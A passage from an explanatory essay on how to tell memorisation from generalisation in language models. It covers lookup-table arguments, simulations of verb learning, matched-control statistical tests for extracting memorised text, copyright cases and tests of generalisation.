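| The universe, on Shieber's crude limit | 10^200 | 670 characters, or 140 words |
| The universe, if the crude limit is too low by a factor of 10^1000 | 10^1200 | 4,000 characters, or 800 words |

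The top row applies Shieber's formula to a language model. The other rows show why he didn't need an accurate figure for the universe's storage capacity. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so even an enormous error in that figure adds only a few minutes to the conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounted for the time signals need to travel through so large a memory. A later blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the resulting test length at no more than a few seconds. The idea may be older than Block's machine. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Copeland found a similar reply, based on practical limits to storage, in remarks Turing made in a 1952 broadcast.

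Block had anticipated part of this reply. He said that anyone who amends the definition of intelligence to require that a system avoid an exponential explosion of search has conceded his point, because that requirement concerns what happens inside the system. He is right, but Shieber answers that a judge can test this internal condition from the outside. Behaviour can rule out the lookup table when combined with a bound on storage, though not by itself.

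The calculation also depends on how the judge chooses the questions. A machine could do well with a small table if the judge asked only questions its builders had foreseen. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and notes that only the person asking the questions can be sure it hasn't happened. A published transcript is therefore weaker evidence for its readers than for the person who chose the questions. Ordinary use of a language model is also a poor sample, because people often ask what many others have asked before. The figure of eight words in the table applies to questions drawn from the whole range of English. A model could easily have stored the answer to a common question such as "What is the capital of Texas?", even if the question were more than eight words long.

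### What the count leaves open

The count excludes a machine that stores a separate reply for every possible conversation, but not machines that store less and use it more cleverly. Block suggested a hybrid with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation of a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Such a hybrid could be vastly smaller than the full table, and most people would say it has no more intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues for a ground rule that the lookup program must be exhaustive and must not rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks.

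That rule is useful in the debate about Block's machine, but someone who says that a language model "only copies" can give up the exhaustive table and say instead that the model recombines stored fragments. Fragments take up very little space. Twenty lists of 1,000 words contain 20,000 entries, and picking one word from each list gives 10^60 different strings, as many as the table had to cover. The hard part is picking the words that answer the question, and we can't tell from the count how a system does that.

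The claim that a system "recombines fragments" excludes almost nothing without an account of how the system picks them. Even the carrying adder, which has a general method, recombines stored single-digit sums. If the fragments are single words, every English speaker recombines fragments. To make the claim useful, its proponent has to state how long the fragments are, how the system chooses among them and what it should therefore get wrong. For example, a system that could only string together whole sentences from its training data should fail whenever a question needs a sentence that nobody has written.

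A rival mechanism can be simulated if it is described in enough detail. In 2026, two linguists simulated a simple memorising mechanism, and their simulation cast doubt on a published conclusion about how a language model learns.

### Does GPT-2 learn classes of verbs first?

Linguists have long disagreed about whether children start with general patterns (the abstraction-first view) or with memorised examples (the exemplar-first view). For example, verbs such as "give" and "sell" often come before "to the" and a recipient, as in "gave it to the family", while verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk" come before "to the" and a place, as in "went to the airport". A learner could pick up this difference between the two classes before it learns how each verb is used, or it could learn the verbs one by one and discover the classes later.

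Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for an answer in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model of a type that OpenAI released in 2019. They used copies of the model saved at 450 points during training. For each verb, they gave the model real sentences that stopped just before the noun, such as one ending in "Toby accordingly goes to the", and averaged its probabilities for the next token. They then measured how far apart any two verbs were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, this is

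D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if the model expects exactly the same words after both verbs, and about 0.693 if it expects entirely different ones.

Jian and Manning tested for knowledge of the classes by checking whether a verb tended to diverge more from verbs of the other class than from verbs of its own. They used the Mann–Whitney test, a significance test for rankings, with a threshold of p < 0.001. To detect knowledge of individual verbs, they used the average divergence between verbs of the same class, which increases as the model learns what distinguishes each one.

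They compared 35 verbs like "give" with 36 verbs of motion. Differences between the two classes emerged 50 training steps before differences within each class. They also compared two classes of verbs that take "with", one including "speak" and "meet" and the other including "spray" and "load". In that comparison, differences between and within the classes emerged at the same time. The model did not learn about individual verbs first in either comparison.

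Jian and Manning also built a rival for comparison, a simple exemplar-first learner that counted which words occurred after each verb in GPT-2's training text. When they applied the same measurement to it, verbs of the same class diverged from one another before the classes separated, whereas in GPT-2 the classes separated first. They took this as confirmation that GPT-2's order of learning came from a bias towards abstraction and not from the text.

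### Two learners that only memorise

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, asked whether a learner with no abstractions could show the same order as GPT-2. They simulated two classes of verbs, one of 35 and one of 36, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words. In one setting, all the verbs shared 10 of these, verbs in the same class shared another 25, and the remaining 15 were more or less unique to each verb. The learners estimated each verb's probabilities only from that verb's data, so nothing they learned about "sell" could affect "give".

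Houghton and Kapatsinski turned Jian and Manning's two measures into exact rules for when each kind of learning begins:

- Learning of the classes begins when at least 10 per cent of the verbs pass the ranking test.
- Learning of individual verbs begins when the average divergence within a class exceeds 0.01 and stays above it for three steps in a row.

The rule for classes requires only that some divergences be larger than others, so they can all be tiny, whereas the rule for individual verbs requires the divergences to reach a certain size.

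One of the two learners is noiseless. Its estimate for a verb moves smoothly from a uniform distribution, in which all 1,000 words are equally likely, to the verb's true distribution:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution

Here α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. The learner acquires a verb's class-wide preferences and its individual preferences at the same rate, so neither comes first. But the two rules give different starting points. While α is small, every divergence grows roughly in proportion to α². Suppose that early on the divergences are about 0.0010 within classes and 0.0015 between them. The ranking test can already detect the difference, but the average within a class must still grow tenfold to reach 0.01, which requires α to roughly triple.

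Houghton and Kapatsinski ran this learner 5,400 times, using 108 combinations of settings. It appeared to learn the classes first in 85 per cent of the runs and the individual verbs first in 12 per cent. In the other 3 per cent, neither kind of learning registered. The exceptions mostly occurred when the classes had few distinctive words in common and the strength of the preferences varied widely.

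The other learner sees one word at a time and is a version of Jian and Manning's counting baseline. After n observations of a verb, its estimate for a word is

(number of times the word followed the verb + k) / (n + 1,000k)

The constant k determines how much weight the learner gives to its initial assumption that all words are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent. A single observation raises the probability of the observed word to 9 per cent if k is 0.01, but only to 0.2 per cent if k is 1. Suppose the learner has seen two verbs of the same class once each, followed by different words. Their divergence is about 0.06 if k is 0.01, which is far above the threshold of 0.01, but less than 0.0002 if k is 1.

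| Learner | Classes appear first | Individual verbs appear first | Tie, or nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| k = 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| k = 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| k = 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Noiseless | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Every learner in the table only memorises. The order changes because the learners differ in how strongly they react to a single observation. As k grows, the counting learner behaves more like the noiseless one. The pattern held across the range of thresholds that Houghton and Kapatsinski tried. When they made some verbs much more frequent than others, as in real text, the switch still occurred, but only at a k of about 3 to 5.

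Jian and Manning had set k to 0.5. Their baseline learned individual verbs first, and the simulations suggest this may be because it was too sensitive to single observations, although values of k from an artificial vocabulary don't carry over directly to real text. Their result still counts against the idea that GPT-2 is a memoriser as sensitive as the one they built, but not against the idea that it is a less sensitive one.

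### What GPT-2's order of learning is worth as evidence

Suppose an abstraction-first learner would show the classes first 90 per cent of the time. Seeing the classes first would then be overwhelming evidence for abstraction over the memoriser at k = 0.01, which never showed them first. It would be almost no evidence for abstraction over the noiseless memoriser, which showed them first 85 per cent of the time, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. The simulated percentages depend on the settings Houghton and Kapatsinski chose, so they are not estimates for real models, but the choice of rival clearly makes a huge difference to the strength of the evidence.

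Before treating a pattern as the signature of a mechanism, researchers should apply the same measurement to the rival mechanism. Many studies skip this step. Jian and Manning did it, but they tested only one version of the rival. If a rival has an adjustable setting, researchers should test it across the plausible range of that setting, especially where it comes closest to producing the pattern.

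Houghton and Kapatsinski say that GPT-2 may well learn abstractions first, but that the order of onsets doesn't establish it. Their verbs were artificial, so they haven't shown that a less sensitive memoriser would learn the classes first from real text. Rerunning Jian and Manning's baseline with larger values of k would settle that. It would also help to test individual verbs with a relative rule, the kind already used for classes. For instance, researchers could split each verb's sentences in half and check when the halves begin to resemble each other more than they resemble other verbs of the same class.

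Jian and Manning also report evidence that the simulations don't cover. They tracked the probabilities of four nouns during training and found that those of "public" and "family" kept changing in step across verbs like "give" for longer than across verbs of motion. This adds little, because a noiseless memoriser would also show such agreement. Its probability for "public" rises steadily for every verb that ends up favouring that noun.

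Jian and Manning's results on relative clauses are harder for a memoriser to match. They compared sentences such as "The person that they sold the land to" with "The person thinks that they sold the land to". In the relative clause, no noun should follow "to", because "the person" is already the recipient. Both kinds of sentence use the same verbs, so a learner that keeps just one list of words for each verb couldn't tell them apart. GPT-2 began to treat them differently across whole groups of verbs at once, at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". A memoriser would have to store something about sentence structure to do the same, and Houghton and Kapatsinski did not simulate one that does. However, the measurement again combined a ranking test with an average divergence, so it needs the same check. Jian and Manning also acknowledge that the order in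 which GPT-2 learned different constructions could reflect how common each one is.

Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest why GPT-2 might resemble an insensitive memoriser. They cite Kapatsinski's finding that transformers weigh what they have observed about an individual item against averages for its class, and they argue that this need not involve abstraction. But if a transformer uses class averages, what it learns about "sell" affects what it expects after "give", which their definition of a memoriser rules out. The suggestion therefore makes GPT-2 look less like the learners they simulated.

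They also doubt that the distinction between class knowledge and item knowledge makes sense for a neural network, since part of what a model knows about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell". Even if the two are inseparable inside the model, researchers can still test whether data on one verb changes its predictions for another. In Jean Berko's classic 1958 experiment of this kind, children who had never met the word "wug" produced the plural "wugs". For a language model, researchers could remove every sentence in which "sell" comes before "to the" from the training data, then check whether the model still expects a recipient after "sell ... to the". The memorisers that Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated would have no data for that verb and would treat every word as equally likely. A model that passed could not be one of these memorisers, whatever their value of k, but it could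 still be a learner that stores examples and answers by analogy with the most similar verbs.

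## Testing the claim that a model reproduces memorised text

A language model that receives the opening of a newspaper article and continues it word for word may have memorised the article. Getting a model to produce memorised text by prompting it is called extraction. The match alone doesn't prove extraction, because a model can also produce text from its training data by repeating its prompt or by predicting ordinary English well. To rule out these explanations, researchers run the same procedure on text the model can't have memorised and compare the results.

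### Matches that mean little

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) begin with a deliberately extreme example. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, passages from Wikipedia and told it to repeat each one exactly. It succeeded with 70.1 per cent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages from entries written after its training data ended. Because the model was copying from the prompt in both cases, the first figure does not show that it had memorised the passages in its training data.

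A serious method can have the same problem. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorised a sentence if some prompt with fewer tokens than the sentence makes the model produce it. They reasoned that a prompt that short can't supply the whole sentence, so the model must supply the rest. A program searches for such a prompt and usually ends up with something close to gibberish.

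Cooper and colleagues tried this method on Llama 2 13B with two sports quotations. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", the program found a 14-token prompt. The other quotation came from the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. It has 23 tokens and starts "You're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario". The program found a 22-token prompt, which gave away part of the answer by including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but success with this method is not enough to show it.

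The Brunson quotation shows that false positives can happen under a looser criterion for success, but not how often. Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the criterion because in 11 of 16 runs, the prompts that the released code marked as successful did not make the model write out the sentence. They instead accepted a typical probability of 0.9 per token, which a 23-token sentence can reach with a total probability of only 9 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found no false positives when they tested news articles from after the training cutoff, although they did not use the models from their main results.

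Very short matches are also weak evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts every matching run of five or more words to measure how much of a book a model can recite. Its prompts are detailed plot summaries, which supply names, events and distinctive phrases. The study discards five-word runs that appear in the prompt, but Cooper and colleagues point out that a model could still build a matching phrase from words scattered through the summary. The study didn't run the procedure on books the model had never seen, which would have shown how often this happens.

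### Human writing as a baseline

People repeat familiar phrases too, so some overlap with the training data is normal. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) used human writing to estimate how much overlap to expect. In their set of tests, RAVEN, they give a model the opening of a document that was not in its training data and let it write about 1,000 more words. They then count the word sequences that occur neither in the training data nor earlier in the document, and compare this with the same count for what the human author wrote next.

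For three models trained on Wikipedia articles, only 2 to 3 per cent of the two-word sequences in their text were new, compared with 6 per cent in human text. Such low figures do not show almost total copying, because few two-word sequences were new in the human text either. Of the three-word sequences, 17 to 22 per cent were new in the models' text and 31 per cent in the human text. The models therefore reused familiar short phrases more than people did. For sequences of more than six words, however, a larger share were new in the models' text than in the human text.

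Despite these averages, GPT-2, the largest model in the study, occasionally reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that models copy passages this long mainly when they occur many times in the training data. For instance, the Wikipedia collection had 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three models trained on the collection produced one 100-word passage that occurred in it 56 times.

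Novel text is not necessarily good, since random nonsense is highly novel. When McCoy and colleagues changed how the models picked words, every change that made the text more novel also lowered its quality by their rough measure.

RAVEN can show whether a model copies more or less than people do overall, but not whether it has memorised a particular passage. Testing that requires a baseline from the model's own predictions, because human writing doesn't show how well that model could have predicted the passage without training on it.

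### How a matched comparison works

Cooper and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test, which has five steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates.
2. Collect controls, which are passages that the model can't have seen but that otherwise resemble the candidates in source, format and length.
3. Choose a score. One option is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculate the probability that it produces the next 50 exactly.
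4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, which is how often the test may claim memorisation of a passage that was not in the training data.
5. Score the candidates and controls in exactly the same way, and claim memorisation only for a candidate that scores high enough compared with the controls.

With N controls, the p-value for a candidate is

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

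Suppose there are 99 controls and two score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (1 + 2) / 100 = 0.03, which is low enough for a claim at the 5 per cent level. At most four controls may match or exceed the candidate's score at that level, so the candidate must score higher than the fifth-highest control.

A test with only nine controls cannot support a claim at the 5 per cent level, because even a candidate that beats all nine has p = 1 / 10 = 0.10. A claim at that level requires at least 19 controls, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999.

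The formula works because a candidate that is just another unseen passage, selected in the same way as the 99 controls, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Its chance of being in the top three is therefore 3 per cent. This holds however the scores are distributed. Statisticians call this kind of test a conformal test.

The test deals with the earlier problems without special rules. If the prompt tells the model to repeat a passage, the controls score as high as the candidates and the threshold rises with them. A model that can add will give "95" a high probability after "36 + 59 =", but it will do just as well on sums that were not in its training data, so its answer does not count as evidence of memorisation.

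A p-value of 0.03 means that an unseen passage would rank this high about 3 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the model hasn't memorised the passage. The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at the 0.1 per cent level should expect about five false claims. With the simplest correction, keeping the chance of even one false claim down to 0.1 per cent would take about five million controls. Methods that instead limit the share of claims that are false need fewer controls.

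### Results for Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and the controls were 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it.

When the model always chose the most probable next token, it exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive floor, calculated from the controls, was 1.84 per cent. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate (1.84 / 7.54 = 24 per cent) could therefore occur even if the model had not seen the text. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the floor was 0.04 per cent. That floor came from a single control, which turned out to contain older text.

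Cooper and colleagues also used the exact probability of each continuation as the score, which distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. They set the threshold so that about 0.1 per cent of unseen passages would exceed it. For 10 tokens, the threshold was 0.95, because a capable model can predict many short continuations with near certainty. For 50 tokens, it was about 0.000009.

The table shows the chance, given these results, that a Wikipedia passage was in the training data, assuming even odds beforehand.

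| Test | Training passages that pass | Unseen passages that pass | Chance it was in the training data, after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat this passage | 70.1% | 70.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Next 10 tokens, exact match | 7.54% | 1.84% | 80% | 49% |
| Next 50 tokens, exact match | 0.74% | 0.04% | 95% | 50% |
| Next 10 tokens, probability above threshold | 1.16% | 0.10% | 92% | 50% |
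| Next 50 tokens, probability above threshold | 2.74% | 0.10% | 96% | 49% |

A longer match is rarer but much better evidence of memorisation. Using the model's probabilities finds over three times as many 50-token passages as exact matching.

Failing the test, however, is very weak evidence that a passage was missing from the training data, because about 97 per cent of the training passages failed even the most sensitive of these 50-token tests. The test limits false positives, but not how many memorised passages it misses. A model may have stored a passage that it would produce only after a different or longer prompt. A developer who reports a failure has therefore not shown that the model didn't memorise the passage, let alone that it was never trained on it.

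Cooper and colleagues found that larger models had memorised more. After allowing a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and subtracting it, they counted 7.6 per cent of 50-token passages as memorised by the model with 7 billion parameters, 9.1 per cent by the one with 13 billion and 11.4 per cent by the one with 32 billion. They set each model's threshold according to how well it predicted the controls, so the difference is not just because larger models predict text better.

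### Results for whole books

A copyright dispute is usually about a particular book, not a random sample of passages. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They scored every 50-token stretch of each book given the 50 tokens before it. For each pair, they took the highest score in the later book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for the earlier book.

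| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Share of the earlier book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | Almost none |

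These thresholds are so low because they are probabilities for 50 tokens in a row. A probability of 10^−21 corresponds to about 0.38 per token, which is a good average for someone guessing each next word of a novel. Once the researchers had removed quotations from older texts, Llama's probability never exceeded 10^−21 for any 50-token stretch of *The Secret of Secrets*.

The book results have no false-positive rate, because each candidate book has only one control book, and the control's overlapping stretches are not independent samples. Another novel by Dan Brown might contain a more predictable stretch and so set a higher threshold. However, the finding that Llama had memorised large parts of these books doesn't depend on the exact threshold. When Cooper and colleagues made all the thresholds 100,000 times higher, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4 per cent of *The Hunger Games*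 and 28.4 per cent of Coates's book still passed.

A user might still be unable to get those parts out. If a passage has a probability of 10^−21, someone would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would produce it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls from 68.5 to 12.3 per cent.

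A method that tracks many promising continuations at once, instead of sampling randomly, recovered 10.4 per cent of the book word for word, using about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts per passage. This included 1.8 per cent of the book that 100,000 random attempts would not have reliably produced.

### When the controls are badly matched

If some controls were in the training data, they may score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses memorised passages. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls, taken from 2024 Wikipedia entries, reused older text. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent at the strictest false-positive rate their sample allowed, about 0.02 per cent. For a book, one famous quotation in the control could ruin the comparison. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes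 Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for some reason other than memorisation, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many false positives. Controls written after the training cutoff may well have this problem. News reports in the training data also cover the events in a Wikipedia entry about a 2022 election, whereas an entry about a 2024 election may describe events that appear nowhere in that data. The model could therefore predict the first entry more easily even if it was not trained on that entry. Similarly, the training data probably includes reviews and plot summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, but none of *The Secret of Secrets*.

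Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is a best effort and may leave some differences between candidates and controls. Knowing the plot of a novel is unlikely to explain long exact passages that score many orders of magnitude above the threshold, but it could matter for passages just above it. A developer could avoid the problem by picking documents at random before training and holding them back. Candidates and controls would then differ only by chance and by whether the model had seen them. Outsiders can't do this for a finished model, and for some texts they have no close match. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a test of the existing ones has to use other mysteries or general English prose, which makes the claim weaker.

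Researchers also disagree about what extraction shows, partly because they treat near-duplicates differently. *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reproducing a text is unreliable evidence that the text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues object that the study left near-duplicates of its test passages in the training data, so the model could have memorised those. Both sides have a point, because a model that never trained on a particular copy of a text could still have memorised the text from near-duplicates.

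### Tests with other baselines

In February 2026, Tiwari and colleagues proposed a ratio that measures how much more probable a passage's ending is after its own opening than after random openings. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of only 3, while an obscure mention of the "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. The test needs no unseen documents or additional training, so it is an easy way to filter out names and stock phrases that are likely even after random openings.

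The ratio is less suitable for establishing memorisation. Tiwari and colleagues set each model's threshold at the average ratio for a collection of easily predicted sequences, so some of those sequences will usually exceed it. They say this threshold doesn't guarantee a fixed false-positive rate. A tester using the ratio can also mistake a sum that the model worked out for a memorised one, an error that a matched comparison with unseen sums would reveal.

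A low ratio doesn't rule out memorisation either. About 40 per cent of the reproducible passages in one test set had ratios too low to pass, although each passage occurred only once in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these passages had commonplace endings. But training on a passage can also raise the probability of its ending after unrelated openings, as they note about another experiment, and that lowers the ratio. The ratio is useful for sorting through many passages quickly, and matched controls are useful for testing a claim that somebody is likely to dispute.

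Researchers can also keep the passage the same and change the model. In membership inference, which means inferring whether a text was in the training data, they may train many reference models, some with the passage and some without, and see which group the model under investigation resembles. This is close to the comparison behind counterfactual memorisation. It avoids having to find a similar passage, but the reference models must be similar to the model under investigation, and training them is just as prohibitively expensive for large commercial models.

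The number of reference models also limits how low a false-positive rate the test can support. Cooper and colleagues explain that ranking a model against 256 others can't support a rate below about 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues (2022) reached lower rates by fitting a bell curve to the scores and extrapolating, so the reliability of those rates depends on how well the curve fits.

### Tracing a model by its training order

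Another kind of memory test checks whether one model derives from another. Suppose a company suspects that a competitor has taken its model, trained it a little further and released it under a new name. Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this, which Potts, a co-author, explains in the essay *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026). The company measures the probability that the competitor's model assigns to each of a sample of the company's own training examples, then checks whether those probabilities correlate with the order in which the examples appeared in its own model's training.

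This works because models partly forget. Potts includes a measurement by Jing Huang, in which OLMo 2 7B received a new text once during continued training. Its average loss on the text (the average of −log p per token) fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the rest of the 200 steps. The loss of a model that hadn't received the text stayed near 2.74. So at the end of training, a model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to the examples it saw most recently than it otherwise would. Potts compares the model to a palimpsest, a manuscript with older writing faintly visible beneath the new.

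If the company shuffled its training examples at random, a model unrelated to its own should show no correlation with the training order, because easy and difficult texts are spread evenly through it. With just five equally difficult examples, the chance that an unrelated model would rank them in exactly that order is 1 in 120. A real test uses far more examples and looks for a weak tendency rather than a perfect ranking. Random shuffling guarantees that earlier and later examples differ only by chance, which controls from a later date can't guarantee.

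According to Potts, the test still works after the model has been modified, for example by further training, and a variant needs only text that the suspected copy has generated. Potts calls the test "extremely effective", though as a co-author he is not an independent judge. Earlier evidence was mixed. The team that released the Pythia models had found that memorised passages did not tend to come from the beginning or end of training. Potts thinks the team missed the effect because it counted only exact recitations, which are too crude a measure to detect such a faint trace.

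A strong correlation supports the claim that one model derives from the other, but it doesn't show that either model can reproduce any particular passage. A model trained separately on the same data in the same order would presumably show the correlation too, so the company would also have to rule out that others had used its training order.

### What courts have held about models

In court, the law determines who must prove what. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether a trained model contained copies of protected works.

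In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics, and held that the model had memorised them. It also held that their presence in the model's parameters was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the copies in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

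When lyrics are long and distinctive, the length of the match is a sound basis for inferring that the model memorised them. Chance is easy to rule out, but it is harder to rule out that the model predicted the words without having memorised them. This is hardly plausible for a whole song, but for a single line of a love song, a court should ask how often the model correctly completes similar lines from songs that were not in its training data.

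*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London rejected this argument, holding that the model's weights do not store or reproduce the copyright works. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

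The two courts could both be right about the facts, since they considered different models. The claims also need different amounts of evidence. A few good examples can establish that a model has memorised certain lyrics, but failing to extract an image is weak evidence that a model stores none of the millions of images in its training data.

Cooper and colleagues say that people involved in lawsuits now frequently cite research on extraction, sometimes for stronger claims than it can support. By their measure, Llama has memorised over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but users could realistically obtain only about an eighth of it by repeated prompting. Which of these shares counts as a copy is a legal question that courts can't settle with statistics. Two of the team discuss it in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026).

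Some politicians want to change who has to prove whether a work was in the training data. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would have courts presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication made this plausible. The provider could then prove otherwise. In the European Parliament, a 2025 draft report by Axel Voss proposed a similar presumption against developers that don't meet their duty to disclose what they trained on. The argument for such rules is that the developer has the records of what it used.

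A presumption of this kind settles a case when evidence is missing, but it doesn't make it more likely that the developer used the work. It also concerns only use in training, and a model may show almost no sign of having memorised a book that everyone agrees was in its training data, as with *Killer Instinct*.

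## Testing the claim that a model generalises

To test whether a model generalises, researchers ask it questions whose answers it is unlikely to have stored. The table lists four common tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a memorising system does | What a generalising system does | What else could cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions held back from training | Fails, unless it has stored something similar | Scores about as well as on the training questions | The held-back questions are harder |
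| Questions written after training ended | Fails, unless they resemble older ones | Scores as well as on older questions of equal difficulty | The new questions are harder or depend on recent events |
| Familiar questions with new names and numbers | Gives the answer to the original question | Gives the new answer | The new arithmetic is harder or the wording is awkward |
| Familiar tasks with a changed rule | Follows the usual rule | Follows the new rule | The model misreads the instructions, or the new rule needs more steps |

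### Held-out and newly written questions

A system can pass a held-out test by using clues that the test's writers left by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment with SNLI, a test in which a system reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first. A classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 67 per cent, about twice what guessing would achieve. The held-out questions contained the same clues as the training questions, so holding them out did not reveal the classifier's reliance on those clues.

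It is also hard to be sure that any test questions were held out of a large language model's training data. Published tests spread across the web, which leads to contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Habibi and colleagues cite a finding that methods for detecting contamination often disagree. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that newer models' better results on an old test may come from repeated exposure to it.

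Questions written after a model's training data ended can't be in that data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics exam for American school students. The models did worse on the 2025 exam, although human contestants had done better on it, which suggests that it wasn't harder. The paper therefore suggests that the 2024 questions had contaminated the training data. This is only modest evidence, because each year's exam has 30 questions and an exam that is easier for people may still be harder for a model.

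A good score on a new exam is also limited evidence of generalisation, because examiners reuse the same kinds of problem.

### New numbers and new words

Suppose that in a well-known problem, Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5, which leaves 31. A tester changes the problem so that Omar has 4 boxes of 13 pencils and gives away 6. A model that repeats the original answer outputs 31, and one that works out the new problem outputs 46. If the tester had chosen 7 boxes of 48 pencils, with 59 given away, a wrong answer might only be a mistake in the harder arithmetic. A model could also pass by storing the pattern "multiply, then subtract" and filling in the numbers. That is a form of generalisation, but it would fail on a problem that needed a different pattern.

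The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which varies school mathematics problems. Other writers have cited it as evidence that models can't reason, but a lower score when the numbers change is weaker evidence than they suggest, for the reasons the pencil problem illustrates.

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli changed the words instead in *Lexical Popularity* (2026). They used four OLMo and Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. First they scored each test question by how often its seven-token sequences occurred in the training data. All four models tended to do better on questions with more common sequences. The difference in accuracy reached 20 per cent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but was small on tests of grammar.

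Questions with common wording might happen to be easier, so Ruzzetti and colleagues also replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, usually rarer ones. Accuracy fell by 16 to 28 per cent of its original level on PIQA and two other tests, one on cause and effect and the other on predicting the last word of a story. OLMo 7B's accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions, for example, fell from 85 to 65 per cent. Scores on grammar tests fell by 7 to 16 per cent.

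Some of the synonyms probably didn't fit. Another language model classified about 5 per cent of a sample of altered sentences as changed in meaning. If that figure is right, those changes account for at most about five of the 20 points OLMo lost. People might also find rarer words harder, so a comparison with people would help here too.

The models depended on familiar wording without reciting it word for word. Ruzzetti and colleagues measured signs of memorisation, such as how well each model could complete a question from its first half. Using these measures to predict which answers were correct worked about as well as assuming that they all were. A search for memorised test questions can therefore find nothing even when a model's success depends heavily on the wording of its training data.

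### Adding in base 9

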